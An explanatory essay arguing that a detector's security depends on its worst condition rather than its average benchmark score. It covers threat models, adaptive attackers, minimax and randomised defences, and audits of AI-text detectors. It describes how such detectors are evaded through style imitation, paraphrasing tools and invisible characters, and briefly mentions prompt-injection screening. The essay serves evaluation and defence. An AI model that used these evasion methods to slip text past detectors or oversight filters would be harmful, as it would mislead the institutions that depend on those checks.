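# Why a detector's security depends on its worst condition, not its average score

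## Detectors, conditions and attackers who can choose

A detector scores an input and flags it as an attack, a fake or a violation when the score passes a threshold. Email providers use detectors to filter spam, and companies use them to spot intruders in network traffic. Phones that unlock by face need one to reject masks and photographs. Universities use them to check student essays for text from a language model. Developers of AI assistants use them to screen web pages and emails for prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the assistant will read.

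Buyers and researchers usually judge a detector by its average score on a benchmark, a fixed collection of examples with known labels. In most of the uses above, however, the detector faces people who want to get past it and can choose how. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, warned that average performance might then be the wrong measure and proposed looking for good performance under the worst type of attack instead.

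### From score to verdict

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, audited four AI-text detectors and described them all the same way. Each detector gives a text a score *s* between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the text is more likely to have come from an AI, and flags the text if *s* ≥ τ. The developer or the user chooses the threshold τ.

Two kinds of error can follow. Suppose a university tests a detector on 2,000 essays, half from an AI and half from students (the numbers are invented):

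| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Human-written essays | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, which many papers call the false-negative rate, is the share of attacks that the detector fails to flag, here 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it wrongly flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Each rate uses only its own row, so neither changes if the pile contains fewer AI essays, but the mix of flagged essays does. In a pile of 10,000 essays with only 100 from an AI, the same detector would flag 92 AI essays and 495 human ones.

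Raising τ makes the detector accuse fewer students but miss at least as many AI essays. A miss rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate at the same threshold. For *RAID*, a large benchmark for AI-text detectors, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tuned each detector's threshold until it wrongly flagged 5% of the human texts, then counted how many machine texts it caught. One of their twelve detectors, ZeroGPT, could not get its false-positive rate below 16.9%. Jabarian and Imas first picked, for each detector and genre, the threshold with the largest gap between the share of AI texts caught and the share of human texts wrongly flagged. This shows each detector at its best, but a university that sets one threshold for all its essays cannot tune it to each genre.

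### A benchmark as a grid

A condition is a circumstance under which the detector operates, such as the language, the genre, the model that wrote the text or any disguise applied to it. A cell is one combination of conditions, for instance scientific text from one model in an imitated style. Most benchmarks are grids of such cells, whether or not their makers present them that way. Epoch AI built a small grid in 2026 to test style imitation, with three genres, three models and 33 passages in each of the nine cells.

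The grid in RAID is much larger. It has eleven models, eight domains (news, recipes, poetry and so on) and eleven disguises, including British spelling, look-alike letters from other alphabets and invisible spaces. Each model generates text in two ways, by always picking the most likely next word or by drawing it at random, and the six models that offer a repetition penalty do both with and without it. Counting undisguised text as a twelfth disguise option, the grid has 3,264 cells and over six million texts.

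A single score for the whole grid is a weighted average. If cell *c* holds *n*<sub>c</sub> of the *N* attacks in the test and the detector misses a share *m*<sub>c</sub> of them, then

average miss rate = Σ (*n*<sub>c</sub> / *N*) × *m*<sub>c</sub>

A cell's weight is its share of the examples, which often depends on practical circumstances unrelated to how attackers behave. In RAID, the six models with a repetition penalty produced 59,884 undisguised texts each and the other five produced 29,942 each, so each of the six has twice the weight in the total. With those weights, Binoculars, an open-source detector, caught 79.6% of the undisguised machine text. If every model had equal weight, the figure would be 83.4%.

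Genre has the same effect in the corpus that Jabarian and Imas used. For each AI model they had 1,992 passages, of which 1,000 were excerpts from novels and only 100 were restaurant reviews. On text from the model Gemini 2.0 Flash, the commercial detector GPTZero missed none of the novel excerpts and 7% of the restaurant reviews. Its miss rate is about 1.5% when all the passages are pooled, but about 2.9% when the six genres are weighted equally. The ranking of detectors can also depend on the mix of texts. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that rankings changed substantially across the four domains of a 32,000-text benchmark.

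Conditions affect legitimate inputs as well. Researchers who test a disguise usually apply it to machine text and compare the result with untouched human writing. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) applied the same changes to both. When invisible characters were added, detectors flagged up to 98% of human documents, which suggests that they were reacting to the characters and hardly at all to who wrote the text. A grid of miss rates should therefore be accompanied by false-positive rates for the same conditions.

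### What the attacker chooses and what the task fixes

An attacker can't always choose every condition in a grid. A student who wants an AI to write a chemistry essay has to hand in an essay about chemistry, in the language of the course and at roughly the set length. The student can still choose the model, the prompt, and whether to put the text through a paraphrasing tool. This student can therefore exploit a detector's poor performance on one freely available model, but not its poor performance on poetry.

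Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted real attacks by how much freedom they leave:

- Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film it off a television screen, because the viewers will put up with that.
- A spammer can write any message at all so long as the advertisement arrives, and a malware author can write any program that still does its damage.
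- A thief with a stolen phone can hold anything whatever in front of the camera.

They also ask whether the attacker picks the starting point. A spammer who just wants to get some advertisement through the filter can choose among many cells, but one who must deliver a particular message can only change how it is presented.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes the same limits on the attacker in terms of features, the measured properties a detector uses to compute its score. The tester should state which features the attacker can alter and by how much. Altering some features would spoil the attack, and some can only be altered together with others.

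Which conditions an attacker can choose depends on who the attacker is. A firm that sells fake reviews may be able to pick the product category, and therefore the topic of the text, but a student cannot. A chosen condition does not have to look like a trick. In the experiments in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, the choice of generating model and the length of the text shifted detector performance more than any deliberate attack did. An attacker can change the detector's conditions by switching to another chatbot, which takes no skill.

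### Threat models, static tests and adaptive attackers

A threat model states the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence, because a security claim without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A critic's attack that goes beyond the stated limits may teach something useful about the detector, but it does not refute the developer's claim, which covers only attacks within those limits.

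Attackers usually want to get past the detector, though Biggio and colleagues also list attackers who want the system to flag legitimate users and so shut them out. Getting past the detector may not be enough. A prompt injection, for example, must also make the assistant do what the attacker wants, so its attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, can be lower than the miss rate.

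Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge: an attacker may be able to inspect the whole model, submit inputs and read the scores, or see only the final output. Security engineers prefer to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that goes back to the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Under this rule, a defender can rely on a secret key if it is easy to replace, but not on keeping the whole design secret. Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker a large computing budget, because they want to learn whether a defence holds at all, not how many hours it holds for. A tester with a particular attacker in mind, such as the chemistry student, could reasonably assume a much smaller one.

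RAID's explicit threat model assumes a limited attacker who gets one attempt and knows nothing about the detector. The eleven disguises follow from that assumption and make RAID a static test, in which the makers prepare a fixed set of attacks without regard to the detector under test. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the detector. This can be as simple as trying two chatbots and keeping the one whose text gets through, or as laborious as running a search program against the detector's scores for days.

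Gilmer and colleagues explain why the difference matters in terms of who moves first. If the attacker settles on a method without looking at the detector, the attacks follow a stable pattern, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the defender has to commit first, the attacker can search for whatever the finished detector handles badly, so the defender has no stable pattern to sample beforehand. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) calls non-adaptive attacks valuable as a baseline measure of vulnerability, but notes that they often leave out what a resourceful adversary would do next. Carlini and colleagues are harsher and consider evaluation against such attacks "of very limited utility". On either view, failing a non-adaptive test reveals a real weakness in a detector, but passing one doesn't show whether an adaptive attacker would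 succeed.

### Accidents and attackers

Averages make sense when damage is accidental. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers on pictures with 15 types of everyday damage, including snow, frost, fog and blur, each at five levels of severity. They define robustness to such damage as expected accuracy, with each type weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world, though their published score is cruder and weights all 15 types equally. They contrast this expected accuracy with adversarial robustness, which is the minimum accuracy over all the changes an attacker may make to the picture.

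The weights are legitimate in the first case because the weather does not respond to the classifier. A camera that works badly in fog will fail on foggy days, but its failures will not make fog more common. Attackers, however, change their behavior in response to the classifier. Biggio and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption in ordinary testing that the data a classifier receives in use will follow the same distribution as the data its designers collected. Cárdenas and Baras illustrate the problem, half in jest, with Reuters-21578, a standard collection of news stories for testing text classifiers, written by journalists who were not trying to evade a classifier.

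Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure. That failure rate may well be good enough when failures are accidental, but an attacker who finds the failing input can send it again.

In a hypothetical test with two conditions, a detector misses 1% of attacks in the first, which makes up 90% of the test, and 60% in the second, which makes up the other 10%. The average miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%, but an attacker who can choose the condition will always use the second, where the miss rate is 60%.

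Changing the benchmark's mix of examples changes the first of these figures but not the attacker's chance of success. The first figure would be about 1.6% if 99% of the examples were in the easy cell, and 30.5% with an even split. Someone who submits a random example from the original mix does have a 6.9% chance of success. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack.

The 60% is the worst-cell miss rate, the highest miss rate among the cells that an attacker can use. If the second cell consists of poems, the chemistry student can't use it, so the worst-cell miss rate for that student is 1%. An attacker may also be able to use cells that the benchmark lacks, such as text from a model that came out after the test. The miss rates in these uncovered cells are unknown and could be above 60%, in which case even the tester's worst figure would be too low.

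## Why an attacker's choice makes the worst condition decisive

The two-condition test, with miss rates of 1% and 60%, is a special case of a short piece of algebra. The benchmark average is Σ *w*<sub>c</sub> *m*<sub>c</sub>, where *w*<sub>c</sub> is short for the weight *n*<sub>c</sub> / *N* of cell *c*. Once the detector is in use, each cell instead receives some share *q*<sub>c</sub> of the attacks that arrive, so

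miss rate in use = Σ *q*<sub>c</sub> *m*<sub>c</sub>

The tester sets the weights. Attackers who can choose their conditions set the frequencies, and nothing obliges them to copy the benchmark.

A weighted average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so the miss rate in use is at most the miss rate of the worst cell. An attacker who sends every attack through that cell reaches the limit:

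max<sub>q</sub> Σ *q*<sub>c</sub> *m*<sub>c</sub> = max<sub>c</sub> *m*<sub>c</sub>

An attacker can choose the condition to attack under, whatever weight the benchmark gives it, so a buyer who compares detectors by their averages can pick the wrong one. Suppose a benchmark has twenty conditions with equal numbers of attacks. One detector misses 5% of attacks in every condition, while a rival misses 1% in nineteen of them and 50% in the last. The rival has the better average miss rate, 3.45% against 5%, but an attacker who finds its weak condition gets through ten times as often.

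Researchers who train models to work for every group of users rely on the same identity. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, derive it from linear programming: the risk is linear in the mixture weights, so it is highest at a corner, where one group has all the weight. They were concerned with a mix of groups that might differ between training and use, not with an attacker. One of their models, trained in the usual way to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, classified 94.8% of the test pictures correctly overall, but 41.1% in the worst of four groups.

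### Conditions the task fixes

For an attacker like the chemistry student, who controls only some of the conditions, write each cell as a pair (*t*, *a*), where *t* is what the task fixes (the subject) and *a* is what the attacker picks (the chatbot). For a given task the attacker's best chance is the maximum over *a* alone. If tasks come up with frequencies *p*<sub>t</sub> that have nothing to do with evasion, the overall miss rate is

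Σ<sub>t</sub> *p*<sub>t</sub> max<sub>a</sub> *m*<sub>t,a</sub>

Some invented miss rates for student essays show how this differs from the other figures:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry essay | 5% | 30% |
| History essay | 40% | 10% |

The average of the four cells is about 21%. Students who use the better chatbot for each subject get 30% of chemistry essays and 40% of history essays past the detector, or 35% overall if the subjects are equally common. The worst cell, at 40%, is available only for history essays. A student who must choose one chatbot for both subjects does best with A and gets 22.5% through, hardly more than the average. The result therefore depends as much on what the attacker knows when choosing as on the range of choices.

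In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define an image classifier's adversarial risk as its average loss when an attacker replaces each picture from the ordinary data with the most damaging picture within a small distance of it. This average can't exceed the worst case, which is the highest loss on any input.

Sometimes an attacker's task limits the overall mix of attacks but not the choice of any single attack. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) covers this case for models that learn from several sources of data. It requires good performance for every mixture of the sources in a set Λ, which can contain all mixtures or only some. For example, a gang of fraudsters might have to write at least half its messages in Spanish because half its victims read nothing else. For a detector of these messages, Λ would contain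 only the mixtures that are at least half Spanish. If the detector misses 5% of the Spanish messages and 40% of the English ones, the gang can get at most 22.5% of its messages through. *Bayes Security* (2020) proposes a similar compromise for attacks that try to guess a secret. It measures the expected risk for the worst pair of inputs, such as the two users an attacker can most easily tell apart.

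### What an attack is worth

So far the attacker has cared only about getting past the detector. Let *v*<sub>c</sub> be the value to the attacker of an attack that gets through in cell *c*, and *k*<sub>c</sub> the cost of making an attempt there. A profit-seeking attacker then picks the cell with the largest

*m*<sub>c</sub> *v*<sub>c</sub> − *k*<sub>c</sub>

A spammer might face these options (again with invented numbers):

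| | Miss rate | Value if it gets through | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 2% | 100 | 0 | 2 |
| Text reworded by a chatbot | 20% | 100 | 2 | 18 |
| Text inside a distorted picture | 60% | 25 | 5 | 10 |

The filter misses 60% of distorted pictures, its worst cell, but few recipients will bother to read one. The spammer therefore rewords the text instead, and the filter misses 20% of those messages. The worst-cell miss rate is still a valid upper limit on the share of spam that gets through, though it is higher than it needs to be for this spammer. If the spammer expected a loss from every method, they would give up, and no miss rate would describe the outcome.

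Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, use a different payoff. Their attacker keeps the reward even when detected, but then pays a fixed cost. For example, a malicious app earns money for its owner until the app store removes it. With reward *R*<sub>c</sub> and detection cost *d*, the expected payoff is *R*<sub>c</sub> − (1 − *m*<sub>c</sub>)*d*. If the reward is 100 and the detection cost is 50, the attacker profits by 50 even in a cell where the detector misses nothing. Against such attackers, a low miss rate is not enough, and the defender also has to shorten the time before removal or raise the penalty.

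Dritsoula and colleagues criticize much earlier work as too pessimistic because it treats the game as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. Their own game is not zero-sum, since false alarms also hurt the defender. However, they prove that it is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game and solve it that way, so zero-sum methods can be useful even when the attacker's aims aren't the exact opposite of the defender's.

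### Four premises

A defender should expect the worst-cell miss rate only if four premises hold: the attacker can choose the cell, knows which one is worst, has the resources to use it, and loses none of the attack's value by doing so. The two-condition test shows what happens when each premise fails.

If people don't choose conditions to exploit the detector's weaknesses, the frequencies *q*<sub>c</sub> depend on other things, such as which chatbot students already subscribe to. The relevant figure is then the average weighted by those frequencies. The benchmark average of 6.9% is correct only if the benchmark has the same mix of conditions.

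Worst-case reasoning of this kind implicitly assumes that the attacker fully knows the detection rule, as Cárdenas (2006) acknowledges in *Design and Evaluation of Decision Making Algorithms for Information Security*. This is a strong assumption. An attacker who knows nothing and picks one of the two conditions by coin toss gets 30.5% of attacks through. But the attacker's ignorance gives little protection when attempts are easy to make. Someone who tries each condition once has a 1 − 0.99 × 0.40 = 60.4% chance of getting at least one attack through, if the two outcomes are independent.

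A weak condition is less of a risk if attackers must pay enough extra to use it. Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 in either condition. The expected return per attempt is 60 in the weak condition and 1 in the strong one, so the attacker will pay up to 59 extra per attempt to use the weak one. If it costs more than that, the attacker goes back to the strong condition, and the miss rate falls from 60% to 1%.

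A disguise may also damage the attack, as when a paraphrasing tool garbles an essay. If both conditions cost the attacker the same, an attack in the weak condition would have to lose more than 98% of its value before the attacker preferred the strong condition. The wider the gap in miss rates, the more damage an attacker will accept to use the weak condition.

These premises can hold for some attackers and not others, and a population with both kinds will have a miss rate between the two groups' rates.

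### Cells nobody tested

Let *U* be the set of cells the attacker can use and *T* the part of it that the test covered. Leaving sampling error aside,

max over *T* of *m*<sub>c</sub> ≤ max over *U* of *m*<sub>c</sub> ≤ 1

If the highest miss rate in a test is 12%, the tester can conclude only that the worst case is at least 12%, because a cell the test didn't cover can have any miss rate from 0% to 100%.

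Averages don't have this one-sided error. A random sample of the attacks a detector will meet gives an estimate that is about as likely to be too high as too low, and a larger sample brings it closer to the truth. But more samples from the same cells don't correct an estimate of the worst case for the cells left out. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues note that for image classifiers, ordinary test loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected risk, but the loss under any particular attack is biased downwards from the true adversarial risk.

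They also measured how large this bias can be by attacking published defences that had resisted their designers' own attacks. They used a search method that needs no access to the model's gradients, the quantities that most such attacks follow. PixelDefend, a defence for a standard set of small pictures, fell from 75% accuracy to under 10%. A denoising defence for larger photographs fell from 75% to zero. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked pictures, had looked much weaker than PixelDefend, with 47% on the same small pictures, but the new search hardly reduced that figure, so the earlier evidence had ranked the two defences in the wrong order.

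The worst-cell miss rate also depends on how finely the tester divides the grid, because each cell's miss rate is an average over the inputs in it. If the tester splits a cell for Spanish text into formal and informal Spanish, at least one of the parts has a miss rate as high as the whole, so the split can raise the worst-cell miss rate but can't lower it. At the extreme, each cell holds a single input, which a detector without randomness either catches or misses, and the worst-cell miss rate is 100% if the detector misses any input. The figure for a given grid applies to an attacker who can choose between the cells but can't tell in advance which inputs within a cell will get through.

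Sampling cannot establish an upper limit on the true worst case. For that, Uesato and colleagues point to neural network verification, in which researchers replace the attacker's problem with an easier one that they can solve exactly and whose answer limits what any attack could achieve. The guarantee covers only the changes that the researchers wrote into the problem, such as small alterations to each pixel.

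### Security against every feasible attacker

Cárdenas and Baras turned worst-case reasoning into a definition of security. They ask the tester to specify a threat model, the system's purpose, the possible designs, the performance measure and any other assumptions behind the evaluation. The attacker's abilities define a class of feasible attackers, and a system is secure if it meets its performance target against every attacker in that class. A detector claimed to miss at most 10% of attacks is secure in this sense only if its miss rate is 10% or less in every cell that a feasible attacker can use.

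This definition is modeled on cryptography. In one standard test of an encryption scheme, the attacker sees one of two known messages in encrypted form and has to guess which one it is. The scheme passes if no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can do noticeably better than a coin toss. Cryptographers therefore judge the scheme by how it fares against the strongest feasible attacker, not the average one.

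Cárdenas and Baras distinguish evaluation attacks, in which the attacker tries to make the tester's own measure as bad as possible, from base system attacks, in which the attacker has some other goal. A spammer, for example, wants to reach inboxes and doesn't care how many legitimate emails the filter blocks. Assuming an evaluation attack can be too pessimistic, but a detector that meets its target under this assumption will also meet it if the attacker wants something else. Modelling the spammer's real aims gives a more realistic figure, but it may be too favourable if the tester has guessed those aims wrongly.

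Their simplest example has an attacker who can change only how often to attack. An intrusion detector raises an alarm for 75% of attacks and, rather badly, for 50% of normal events. The operator has to decide whether to act on the alarms and wants to be wrong as rarely as possible, counting a missed attack and a needless investigation as one error each. Let *p* be the share of events that are attacks. An operator who ignores every alarm is wrong whenever there is an attack, so the error is *p*. An operator who follows every alarm makes an error in 50% of normal events and 25% of attacks, which comes to

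0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.25*p* = 0.5 − 0.25*p*

Each rule has a bad case. Ignoring the alarms gives an error of 100% if every event is an attack, and following them gives 50% if none is. Now let the operator ignore the alarms with probability π and follow them otherwise. The error becomes

π*p* + (1 − π)(0.5 − 0.25*p*) = 0.5(1 − π) + (1.25π − 0.25)*p*

At π = 1/5 the term with *p* vanishes, and what remains is 0.5 × 4/5 = 2/5.

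| Operator's rule | Error at *p* = 0 | Error at *p* = 2/5 | Error at *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Follow every alarm | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| Ignore with probability 1/5, follow with 4/5 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The attacker can no longer affect the error. No other rule has a lower worst case, because at *p* = 2/5 ignoring the detector and following it both give 40% error, and the two remaining options, investigating everything and doing the opposite of what the detector suggests, both give 60%.

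This guarantee comes with a high error rate when attacks are rare. If 1% of events are attacks, an operator who ignores the detector is wrong 1% of the time, while one who plays the safe mixture is wrong 40% of the time. The game also requires an attacker who benefits from the operator's false alarms. *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, describes such a case. Devices in a wireless network are supposed to pass on each other's data, and an operator is testing watchdogs that report the ones that don't. Selfish devices benefit if the trial fails, so any error in the reports helps them. An ordinary intruder into computer systems would gain little by holding back attacks just to increase the operator's errors.

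In a small experiment in the same paper, Cárdenas and colleagues used real logs to test a crude detector that raised an alarm whenever a program ran with a buffer, the memory set aside for its input, longer than some threshold. They assigned a cost of 850 to a missed attack and 100 to a false alarm. The two weeks of logs used for evaluation contained 81,108 program runs and 13 attacks. A threshold of 399 caught every attack at an expected cost of 0.028 per run, while a threshold of 773 caught ten attacks with no false alarms, at about 0.031 per run. The usual method would therefore choose 399. They then allowed for an intruder who could slip an extra 10% of attacks past the detector and provoke some extra false alarms. Under the worst such intruder, 773 had the lower expected cost. On three other weeks of logs, the cost per run was 0.069 with a threshold of 399 and 0.027 with 773.

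This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the evaluation weeks contained only 13 attacks and other researchers had already criticised the dataset. The three other weeks differed from the evaluation weeks but contained no intruder who had studied the detector, so the experiment shows that a pessimistic allowance can help against ordinary change. Cárdenas concedes that if the bad case never arrives, the defender has chosen a worse setting for no benefit.

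### Two entrances and one unit of inspection

A defender who expects attackers to choose should also divide resources differently. Suppose guards have one unit of inspection to split between a building's front and back entrances. A full unit catches 90% of the smugglers who use the front or 60% of those who use the back, and part of a unit catches proportionally fewer. If the front gets a share *x*, the guards catch 0.9*x* of the smugglers at the front and 0.6(1 − *x*) of those at the back.

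A defender who expects smugglers to use the two entrances equally often, whatever the guards do, should put all the guards at the front. They then catch 90% of smugglers there and none at the back. The average is 45%, the highest of any split. But smugglers who know about the arrangement will all use the back entrance, and the guards will catch none of them.

To protect the weaker entrance the defender moves inspection towards it until neither is weaker:

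0.9*x* = 0.6(1 − *x*), so *x* = 0.4

With 0.4 of the unit at the front and 0.6 at the back, the guards catch 36% at both. This lowers the average by nine percentage points but raises the worst case from 0% to 36%. Any shift in either direction would leave one entrance below 36%, and the smugglers would use it. Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad is called minimax reasoning, because the defender minimises the maximum loss. This split puts more inspection at the back, where it works less well, so it looks wasteful if judged by the average.

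Equal detection rates are the right aim only if both entrances are worth the same to a smuggler. If smugglers can bring goods worth 100 through the front but only 50 through the back, the defender should make their expected gain equal at both entrances. That happens at *x* = 2/3, where the guards catch 60% at the front and 20% at the back, and a smuggler expects to gain 40 at either. The defender should leave an entrance unguarded if it is so unprofitable that smugglers would avoid it anyway.

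Developers can make the same trade when they train a model. Sagawa and colleagues trained two versions of their hair-colour model with a strong penalty on complexity. The version that minimised average error was right on 95.8% of the test pictures overall and 37.8% in its worst group. The version that minimised worst-group error scored 93.5% and 86.7%, losing 2.3 points on average but gaining nearly 49 in the worst group. Without the strong penalty, the worst-group method gained nothing on this task, because both versions fitted the training pictures almost perfectly and had little training error left to reduce. The worst group in training may also differ from the worst condition users meet.

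### Who moves first, and what secrecy adds

In the entrance example, the guards could divide their unit finely. Suppose instead that a single guard has to stand at one entrance all day. If the smugglers can see where the guard is, they use the other entrance and the guard catches nobody. If the smugglers had to choose first and the guard could see their choice, they would choose the back, where the guard catches only 60% of them. The catch rate is therefore 0% or 60%, depending on who has to commit first.

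Choosing entrances at random closes this gap. Suppose the guard picks the front with probability 0.4 and the back with probability 0.6, in secret and afresh each day. A smuggler who knows these odds but not that day's choice faces a 36% risk of capture at either entrance. The smugglers can likewise choose the front with probability 0.4 and the back with probability 0.6. The guard then catches 0.4 × 90% = 36% by standing at the front and 0.6 × 60% = 36% by standing at the back. Neither side can improve on 36% by changing its own odds, even after learning the other's. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a saddle point.

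If the smugglers mix their attacks 40/60, every way of dividing the inspection gives the same average, 36%, which is also the best possible worst case. Under those weights, then, the best achievable average equals the best achievable worst case. *MixMax* (Thudi and Maddison, 2024) proves a similar result for models that must perform well across several groups. If the models are flexible enough to approximate any function, a developer can find the hardest mixture of groups and train on it in the ordinary way. An average can therefore be a sound security measure for a detector, but only under weights that an attacker would choose, and benchmark makers rarely choose weights that way.

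Several papers extend the argument for randomness to classifiers. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) proves that, in its model of attacks, some randomised classifier beats any deterministic one in the worst case. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) gives an example of a randomised classifier against which every attack fails half the time. In their game between attacker and defender, Dritsoula and colleagues also find that the defender has to randomise, and that the defender only needs to mix rules, each of which flags attacks worth more to the attacker than some limit.

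The draw has to stay secret, but the attacker may know the odds, so the defence follows Kerckhoffs's rule. *Secure Detection of Image Manipulation by means of Random Feature Selection* (2018) applies this to detectors of doctored photographs. The detector uses a random subset of the available features, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. A smaller subset makes the detector harder to attack, but it also leads to more mistakes on untampered pictures.

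*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that randomness can weaken a defence. The attacker submits the same input repeatedly until it gets through, with little effort or risk. If a randomised classifier is right about that input with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it is right on all *N* attempts with probability *p*<sup>N</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *N* grows unless *p* is exactly 1. A classifier without randomness gives the same answer every time, so repeating the input doesn't help the attacker.

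They tested this on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on what the copies show. In every configuration they tried, the randomised version did worse against repeated attempts than a version that used the same noise each time. They also ran stronger attacks, which alter the picture to mislead the classifier, against fixed and random versions of three defences. In two of them, the fixed version was about as accurate under attack as the random one. In the third, which cleans pictures with an image-generating model, accuracy under attack was 67% with fixed noise and 88% with fresh noise, so randomness helped. Rotating through just three noise patterns was enough to reach 88%.

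The two groups of papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because the proofs in favour of randomness count one attempt per attack, while Lucas and colleagues count many. In the example of the two entrances, 64% of smugglers get in if the guard arrests everyone caught, since each smuggler then has only one attempt. If the guard only turned them away and they could come back the next day, 87% would get in within two attempts and 95% within three.

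## How much detector performance varies between conditions

In published tests, detectors rarely miss the same share of attacks in every condition. In several tests, the same detector catches nearly all attacks in one condition and misses a third or more in another, and an attacker could move between the two by opening a different chatbot or changing the prompt. If the miss rate were the same in every condition, the average would equal the miss rate in the worst condition, and attackers would gain nothing by choosing among them.

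### Imitating an author's style

In June 2026 Epoch AI tested three commercial AI-text detectors: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The human half of the test had 495 passages of about 500 words from 99 authors, split evenly between blogs, fiction and scientific writing. The passages all date from before 2022, so they almost certainly contain no chatbot text.

The AI passages came from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each author, each model read five of the author's passages and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject it chose. The testers then reduced that subject to a basic request, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog", and gave it to the same model without the sample passages. This produced 297 imitations and 297 basic passages on matching subjects. The testers removed titles and headings so that a detector could not rely on formatting.

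The testers used each detector's verdict at its default setting. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes return "Mixed", meaning part human and part AI. The testers counted that as a miss because no passage was a mixture.

The detectors almost never failed on the basic passages. Pangram missed none of the 297, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two, or 0.7%. They did much worse on the imitations:

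| Imitations missed | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction, Claude | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| Fiction, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Fiction, Gemini | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Blogs, Claude | 3% | 6% | 9% |
| Blogs, GPT-5.5 | 0% | 9% | 33% |
| Blogs, Gemini | 9% | 3% | 15% |
| Science, Claude | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| Science, GPT-5.5 | 15% | 21% | 39% |
| Science, Gemini | 48% | 36% | 27% |
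| All 297 imitations | 10% | 11% | 18% |

A test that used only basic prompts would have hidden this variation. Each detector would have appeared to miss at most about 1% of AI text in every genre, even though Pangram missed a quarter of scientific imitations. A test that included the imitations but reported only a total would have hidden most of the variation too, because Pangram missed just 5% of the 594 AI passages overall.

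Pangram has the lowest average miss rate on the imitations but the highest worst-cell miss rate. In its worst cell, Pangram missed 16 of 33 passages and GPTZero missed 12, but a cell that small can't reliably show which detector is worse. Their averages are also close, with 30 misses for Pangram and 32 for GPTZero. A buyer could reasonably conclude that Originality.ai misses more imitations on average than the others, but not that Pangram is safer than GPTZero.

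A detector's worst-case performance also depends on which conditions the task fixes. If a writer must produce a given genre but can pick any of the three models, the best model for each genre gets 3% of fiction, 9% of blog posts and 48% of scientific text past Pangram. The 48% matters to a scientific journal that screens submissions with Pangram, but it matters little to a fiction magazine.

If the three genres are equally common and every writer uses the model that most often evades the detector in that genre, Pangram misses 20% of the imitations, GPTZero 16% and Originality.ai 27%, which moves GPTZero into first place. These writers would need to know which detector they face, because Gemini is the best choice against Pangram in every genre, while GPT-5.5 is the best against Originality.ai. A writer who used Gemini against Originality.ai would get only 14% of passages through, about half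 the rate with GPT-5.5.

The test used only one evasion method, imitation from five samples, and every passage was about 500 words long. It did not cover paraphrasing tools, editing by hand or other lengths.

### An audit that found almost no errors

Jabarian and Imas reached a much more favourable verdict on Pangram in 2025. They tested it on 24 combinations of six genres and four models. With a threshold tuned to each genre, Pangram missed none of the AI-generated text in 15 combinations and 2% in the worst one, restaurant reviews by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its false-positive rate stayed below 1% in every genre.

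It also did well on passages of under 50 words, missing at most 7% in every cell except those for news. On news passages, it missed 22% of the items by Claude Opus 4 and 11% of those by Gemini, but these percentages seem to come from just nine items per model.

The researchers then ran every AI passage through StealthGPT, a rewriting tool marketed as making AI text look human. Pangram still missed no novel excerpts or résumés, and no more than 5% of the passages in any cell. StealthGPT was much more effective against GPTZero, which missed between 26% and 77% of the passages, depending on the cell.

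*Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a study of the web pages that AI search engines cite, also found no condition in which detection was weak. Pangram and GPTZero correctly labelled all 200 human texts in its sample, including research abstracts and news articles. They also correctly labelled all the AI texts that newer models wrote from a prompt template.

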